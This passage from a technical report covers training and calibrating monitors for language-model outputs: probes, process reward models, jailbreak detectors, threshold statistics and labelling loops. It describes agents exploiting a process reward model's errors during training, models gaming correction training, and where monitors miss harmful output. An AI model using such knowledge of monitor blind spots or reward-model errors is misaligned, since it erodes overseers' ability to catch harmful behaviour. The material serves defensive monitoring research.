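Adding pairs in which both answers were right was an overcorrection. In a mathematics test, the model then changed no right answers to wrong ones, but it also fixed no wrong answers.

Kumar and colleagues got much better results from reinforcement learning on the model's current answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. On the programming problems, accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. The new method scored 60.6% on PaLM 2's faulty programs, almost the same as the old one, so nearly all of its advantage was on the model's own text. Training on current answers wasn't enough by itself, because without measures to prevent it, the model learned to make its first answer as good as possible and then leave it unchanged.

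### Drift and training against the monitor

When developers update a model for reasons unrelated to the monitor (drift), the model's text changes, and the monitor's errors become more or less common by accident. Training against the monitor rewards the model whenever the monitor approves its text, so the model moves towards text that the monitor wrongly approves, even if such text was too rare to matter before.

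*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) measured the second case in ALFWorld, a text game with tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its process reward model estimated how well the current agent would do if it took a given action and then carried on.

In one run, Choudhury trained an agent against a process reward model that had been trained on 10,000 rollouts. After 400 steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the process reward on validation data kept rising. Choudhury also trained several process reward models on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once something went wrong, but their scores all went up.

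Too few rollouts could be one cause. Choudhury set out to compare 10,000 rollouts with 70,000, but the paper reports the fall only for 10,000, so it is unclear whether more would have prevented it. Some indirect evidence suggests that more data helps. In another run with 10,000 rollouts, success dropped from 64% to 32% before it recovered. Training became much steadier, and success reached 82%, when the process reward included a second estimate based on 70,000 rollouts by a reference agent. But this changed what the process reward measured as well as the amount of data.

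Retraining the process reward model each round worked better. A new reward model learned from the latest agent's rollouts, and the agent then trained against it. Like DAgger, this collects data in the states that the current learner reaches. The success rate on 134 unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8% and finally 88.1%. Each round replaced the old labels as well as the old text, because those labels estimated how the previous agent would fare. The experiment therefore can't show which replacement mattered more.

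An outdated process reward model could still be useful for choosing between actions. When the process reward model fitted to the first agent picked the best of 16 candidate actions each turn, the first agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 67.9%, and the second agent's rose from 73.9% to 84.3%. The second agent gained more, perhaps because it proposed better candidates. Choosing among 16 actions also gives an agent far less opportunity to exploit the process reward model's mistakes than hundreds of training steps do.

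Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, calculate how much damage such mistakes can do when a system samples many answers and keeps one that the reward model approves. Let p be the share of sampled answers that are right and α the share of wrong answers that the reward model approves. If it approves every right answer, then with many samples the chance of ending up with a right one is

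p / (p + (1 − p)·α)

If 20% of the model's answers are right (p) and the reward model approves 10% of the wrong ones (α), at most 71% of the approved answers will be right, and further sampling can't raise this ceiling. If an update to the model doubles α to 20%, the ceiling falls to 56%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that rejecting right answers only slows the search, but their proof covers the case where α is zero. With α at 10%, rejecting half of the right answers also lowers the ceiling to 56%.

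They call their remedy "policy-aware", meaning that they train the process reward model for the way a language model will use its scores, which is mostly to rank possible next steps. They don't fit it to one particular language model. The process reward model learns from pairs of a good and a bad step after the same prefix. Many of the bad steps are taken from later in the same solution and placed where they don't yet follow.

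On PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgement, this lowered the share of wrong steps that the process reward model approved from 69.3% to 47.1%. This large gain came from better use of another model's text, since the labels were from the same dataset of GPT-4 solutions that had failed for PaLM 2. But a model that learns to skip routine steps during further training could lose points for correct reasoning, because the process reward model has learned to treat a step that comes early as bad.

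To prepare a process reward model for new mistakes, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a second model to insert errors that the reward model misses, while the reward model learns to catch them. Half of the steps the reward model trains on are correct, and the rest contain errors from current and past versions of the second model, so that the reward model doesn't forget the older kinds. Problem solvers guided by this reward model did 3.4 percentage points better on average than with the strongest alternative. But the errors it trains on are still inserted, and an updated model may make other kinds of mistakes.

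Further training can also change the activations a probe reads, even on identical text. *Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for factual errors trained on the activations of Gemma 3 12B as it wrote its own answers. Other probes graded the model's corrections, and their scores served as the reward in about 360 steps of further training. These reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't earn a reward by changing its own activations. After training, they worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original model's.

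This agrees with the finding by Hollinsworth and colleagues that retraining a probe after fine-tuning made no measurable difference, although Goodfire's training was short. Goodfire's full system, which also made corrections during writing, reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only about 10 percentage points of that came from the model making fewer errors in the first place. If a developer replaces the model with one trained from scratch, the old weights w are useless, because the new activations have no fixed relation to the old ones. The developer can still run the new model over the labelled text to fit a new probe, but all of that text is now off-policy.

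## How to tell which training text will work for a given monitor

A developer who replaces a model still has labelled text from the old one and needs to know whether a probe trained on that text will work on the new one. The experiments described so far can't settle this for a particular monitor, because most of them changed the author of the text together with the kind of error, the length or the labelling process. The developer can separate these factors with a small experiment on their own model.

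### A crossed test

Suppose the developer wants a probe that finds wrong figures in Llama's summaries. The candidates for training text are edited references, another model's summaries, elicited summaries and Llama's ordinary ones. The test trains a probe on each source and runs every probe on every source:

1. Collect articles for which Llama, given a plain request, sometimes gets a figure right and sometimes gets it wrong. Use half of the articles for training and half for testing.
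2. Get a correct and a wrong summary of each article from each source, with the same mistake where possible. If Llama wrote 11 hurricanes, the editor changes the journalist's nine to 11 as well.
3. Drop summaries until the lengths match, both across sources and between correct and wrong summaries.
4. Have the same people label everything, without telling them the source.
5. Place every summary after the same plain prompt, compute the activations, and train one probe per source on the same number of examples.

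The split by article keeps test items out of the training data, where they would inflate the probe's score. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that 207 of the 969 requests in one published test set also appeared in the training set. Length also needs attention because it often differs by label. In the answers that Hollinsworth and colleagues sampled from the 70B Llama, lies averaged 242 tokens and truthful answers 291.

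The result is a grid of 16 AUROCs. The four scores on Llama's ordinary summaries determine which text to use, and the other 12 help explain why. If every probe does best on its own source, the match between training and test text matters. If the probe trained on Llama's text does best everywhere, Llama's text is better training material in general. If all four probes do badly on one source, that source is hard to judge.

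To distinguish the three views, the developer also has to vary the kind of error, which could mean training some probes on wrong figures and others on invented quotations. The AUROCs below are made up, and all measure how well a probe detects wrong figures in Llama's ordinary summaries.

| Training text | If authorship matters most | If text from elsewhere is good enough | If the range of behaviours matters most |
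|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's, wrong figures | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Another writer's, wrong figures | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama's, invented quotations | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Another writer's, invented quotations | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

Some supporters of on-policy training say that a monitor needs training text with both the right author and the right behaviour. They would expect a high score only in the top row.

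A test can easily hide the effect of who wrote the text if the kind of error also varies by accident. When Natarajan and colleagues replaced general instructions to be honest or deceptive with ones about lying under pressure, a probe's AUROC on one part of MASK rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

The test set also has to be large enough. With 100 good and 100 bad summaries, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of almost 0.03, so a gap of 0.05 between two probes could be chance. With 400 of each, the standard error is about 0.014. Scoring both probes on the same summaries and comparing them item by item usually reduces the noise further.

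### Failures of ranking and failures of threshold

If a probe does badly on new text, changing its threshold helps when all its scores have shifted together, but not when good and bad responses have become harder to tell apart.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues studied the difference in detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026). They set each threshold to flag about 5% of harmless prompts, which came from either a curated set of instructions or real chatbot users. The table gives results for a linear probe on Llama 2, averaged over 12 families of jailbreak.

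| Harmless prompts used to set the threshold | False positive rate on real users' prompts | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Curated | 19.8% | 95% |
| Real users' | 4.0% | 71% |

Judging by tests with curated harmless prompts, the probe should catch 95% of jailbreaks at a 5% false positive rate. On real traffic, it can meet either target but not both. With a threshold intended to give a 1% false positive rate, it caught 36% of jailbreaks. The average AUROC was 0.95 throughout.

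AUROC can also be high when a monitor is nearly useless at the false positive rate the developer can accept, because it averages the detection rate over all false positive rates. Another detector in the same study compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples. For one family of jailbreaks on Llama 2, its AUROC was 0.94, but it caught only 11% of the jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 5.4%. At 7.6% it caught all of them, so most of them must have scored just below the first threshold.

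These detectors judge users' prompts, so the figures are not evidence about a model's own text, but they do suggest what to record in a crossed test. For each pair of training and test text, the developer needs the AUROC, the false positive rate at the threshold carried over from training, and the true positive rate after resetting the threshold. If only the false positive rate gets worse, the training text is good enough and the threshold was wrong. If the true positive rate is still poor after the reset, the developer needs different training text or a different monitor.

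### Setting the threshold on the model's own harmless text

The developer needs only harmless responses to reset the threshold, which the monitored model writes in large numbers every day. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about one harmful response, so the developer hardly needs to label the sample. A harmful response with a high score would only make the threshold slightly too high.

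The obvious method is to pick the threshold that flags exactly the permitted share of the sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets with a limit of 5%, and the true false positive rate exceeded the limit about half the time. Their remedy is a stricter threshold. If m of n harmless scores lie above it, the chance that the true rate exceeds a limit α is at most

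Σⱼ C(n, j) · αʲ · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to m

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. For 95% confidence, the developer picks the largest m that keeps this sum at or below 0.05. With 10,000 responses and a limit of 1%, m is about 83 instead of 100.

The strictest threshold this method allows is the highest score in the sample. At that threshold, m is 0 and the sum is (1 − α)ⁿ, so a developer needs at least log 0.05 / log(1 − α) harmless responses. That is 59 responses for a limit α of 5% and 299 for 1%.

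The guarantee holds only if the sample and the later traffic come from the same distribution. Gao used probes on an AI agent to predict whether it would obey malicious instructions planted in its data, and set their thresholds this way. The thresholds were meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases, but the rate on new tasks was 19% to 20%. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a similar problem with a monitor that compares texts. Its threshold flagged none of the 192 harmless replies used to set it. After the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another.

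The scores also have to be independent, which scores from the same session are not. If an alarm on any response stops the whole session, the developer should set the threshold using only the highest score from each harmless session. Otherwise, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate per response can stop almost 10% of harmless ten-response sessions.

### A million responses a day

Suppose a model writes a million responses a day, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones. It then catches 90 a day and misses 10. The number of false alarms depends on the other 999,900 responses:

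| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Harmless responses needed to set the threshold | AUROC needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 0.09% | 29 | 0.965 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 299 | 0.995 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | 2,995 | 0.999 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 29,956 | 0.9998 |

The fourth column gives the minimum for 95% confidence. The last column is based on the assumption that scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for good and bad responses.

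If each alarm takes two minutes to review, a false positive rate of 1% requires about 42 people working eight-hour days, and 10% requires over 400. If a threshold chosen to give a 1% rate on reference text gives 10% on the model's own text, the developer gets 90,000 extra false alarms a day and will notice at once. Resetting the threshold brings false alarms back to 10,000 a day. But the true positive rate may then have dropped from 90% to 50%, which is easy to miss in the daily figures because it means only 40 fewer real alarms among 10,000.

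To measure the true positive rate, the developer needs harmful responses, preferably ones the model wrote without being prompted to misbehave. Even 20 give only a rough estimate. If the monitor catches 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The developer would have to label around 200,000 random responses to find 20 harmful ones.

### Training on a handful of bad examples

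Training a monitor may need fewer harmful examples than testing it. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* compares training on one to ten harmful examples plus an equal number of harmless ones with training on the same harmful examples plus every harmless one available.

The on-policy task used Llama-3.3-70B's answers to MASK prompts, with 340 honest answers in the larger training set. Compared with the balanced sets, using all the honest answers raised AUROC by an average of 0.055 and the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate by 3.4 percentage points. On the spam task, with 1,750 ordinary emails, the gains were 0.045 and 9.3 points. When the training set had 50 to 150 bad examples, the extra good ones barely changed AUROC on either task.

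These averages cover the five designs with the highest AUROC among those tested. A developer with three examples of sabotage couldn't tell which designs those were. The bad examples in training and testing also came from the same benchmark, so the study doesn't test whether a handful of elicited lies is enough to find unprompted ones. When the spam probes trained on emails were tested on text messages, the extra good examples lost most of their advantage, raising AUROC by 0.012 and lowering the true positive rate by 3.1 points.

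The study also used GPT-4o-mini to write more spam from the few real examples. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Probes trained on 10 or 20 times as many examples did worse than probes trained with more moderate increases, probably because they began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

### Getting bad examples in the model's own words

A developer who wants on-policy examples of misbehaviour can sample ordinary responses and keep the bad ones, ask the model to misbehave, or have its good answers rewritten.

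Sampling gives the most realistic examples, but filtering them introduces bias. If a language model picks out the bad responses, the collection contains only errors that model can recognise, and a probe that matches its labels will look better than it is. The number of responses needed depends on how common the errors are. Collecting 100 bad examples takes about 360 responses at the 28% error rate of Llama's news summaries, but a million if only one response in 10,000 is bad.

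Eliciting misbehaviour takes much less effort, but instructed lies can be theatrical, as were some that Hollinsworth and colleagues collected. Models also refuse some requests, so the training text may lack the kinds of misbehaviour they refuse most often.

Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, trained a small classifier on rewritten chatbot replies. GPT-4 acted as a chatbot that had to stick to given facts, then rewrote each of its replies twice, once to make it faithful to the facts and once to add unsupported claims. The classifier had an F1 of 0.76 on the chatbot's unedited replies. Training on human replies, with edited versions as the bad examples, gave 0.63 or 0.70, depending on the method. The test had only 312 replies, so the gap between 0.70 and 0.76 could partly be chance.

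The rewritten errors also resembled the chatbot's natural ones more closely:

| Type of error | Chatbot's own | Rewritten replies | Edited human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an unsupported detail about something mentioned | 54% | 53% | 16–44% |
| Adds a new person, place or thing | 5% | 16% | 37–68% |
| Fits none of the study's categories | 31% | 5% | 2–4% |

Almost a third of the natural errors fitted none of the categories, and rewriting produced few such errors. The labels were also poor, since when people checked a sample, only 51% of the supposedly faithful rewrites were faithful, compared with 41% of the original replies. Rewriting both the good and the bad examples at least keeps signs of editing from giving away the label. If a different model does the rewriting, the developer still has to balance how much of the text under each label comes from that model.

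Because every method has a bias, it makes sense to keep natural examples for the test and train on examples that are easier to get. A developer with only ten natural examples can use them for both training and testing by training ten probes, each with a different example left out, and checking whether each probe detects the example it wasn't trained on.

### A collection loop

A developer can adapt DAgger to a monitor in use:

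1. Train a first monitor on whatever text is available, and set its threshold on a random sample of the model's own responses.
2. Run it on fresh responses.
3. Label some of the flagged responses, some that scored just below the threshold, and a random sample of all the others. Record the chance each response had of being chosen.
4. Add the labelled responses to the training data, but keep a random part of them for testing.
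5. Retrain, reset the threshold and return to step 2.

Further rounds help, even though the model's text stays the same, because harmful responses are rare and each better monitor finds more of them.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop of this kind at OpenAI. The classifier screened text from the company's service for sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm. In an experiment, the researchers started with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds, each time scoring 500,000 texts and choosing about 2,000 to label. About 40% of the texts chosen with the classifier's help had at least one kind of undesired content, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random. For hateful threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%, or about 13 examples per round instead of fewer than one.

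They also compared sources of training text by measuring the area under the precision-recall curve on text from the service. For self-harm, training on 90,000 public examples scored 0.06. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised this to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labelled examples from the service raised it to 0.62. The last step changed the topics and the number of harmful examples as well as the source, so the gain can't be attributed to authorship alone. With only the public labels, a method that also used unlabelled text from the service scored 0.28, so it is useful before the first round of labelling.

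The random sample is necessary even though nearly all the responses the monitor doesn't flag are harmless. A developer who labels only flagged responses never finds the harmful ones the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor catches only 30 of the 100 harmful responses a day. The files contain only those 30 as known cases, so the monitor's measured true positive rate is 100% when the real rate is 30%. Retraining on those files improves the monitor on the kinds of cases it already catches.

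Public moderation labels can miss many unsafe posts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) checked posts on the social network Bluesky by hand. Of the posts that Bluesky's moderation system had labelled as harmful, 84% were unsafe. Of a set of unlabelled posts close to the labelled ones, 35% were also unsafe, about 13 times the 2.7% share among random posts.

Random samples also have a weakness, because they need to be very large. If the monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful responses at a 1% false positive rate, the other 10 are spread over 990,000 unflagged responses. A random sample of 10,000 of these would contain a miss only about one day in ten. If the developer labels 10,000 and finds no misses, there could still be up to about 300 a day at 95% confidence, which would mean a true positive rate of only 23%.

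Labelling responses that score just below the threshold finds misses faster. If the scores are normally distributed, as in the table of false alarms, the 10,000 responses just below the threshold contain about four of the 10 misses. To estimate the total number of misses, the developer must weight each one by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a miss from a group in which the developer labelled one response in 100 counts as about 100 misses.

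This works for harmful responses that score just below the monitor's threshold. An unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour may score no higher than harmless text, in which case few examples will appear among the flagged responses or those near the threshold. The random sample can still include it, but if it occurs in 10 of every million responses, finding each case takes about 100,000 labels.
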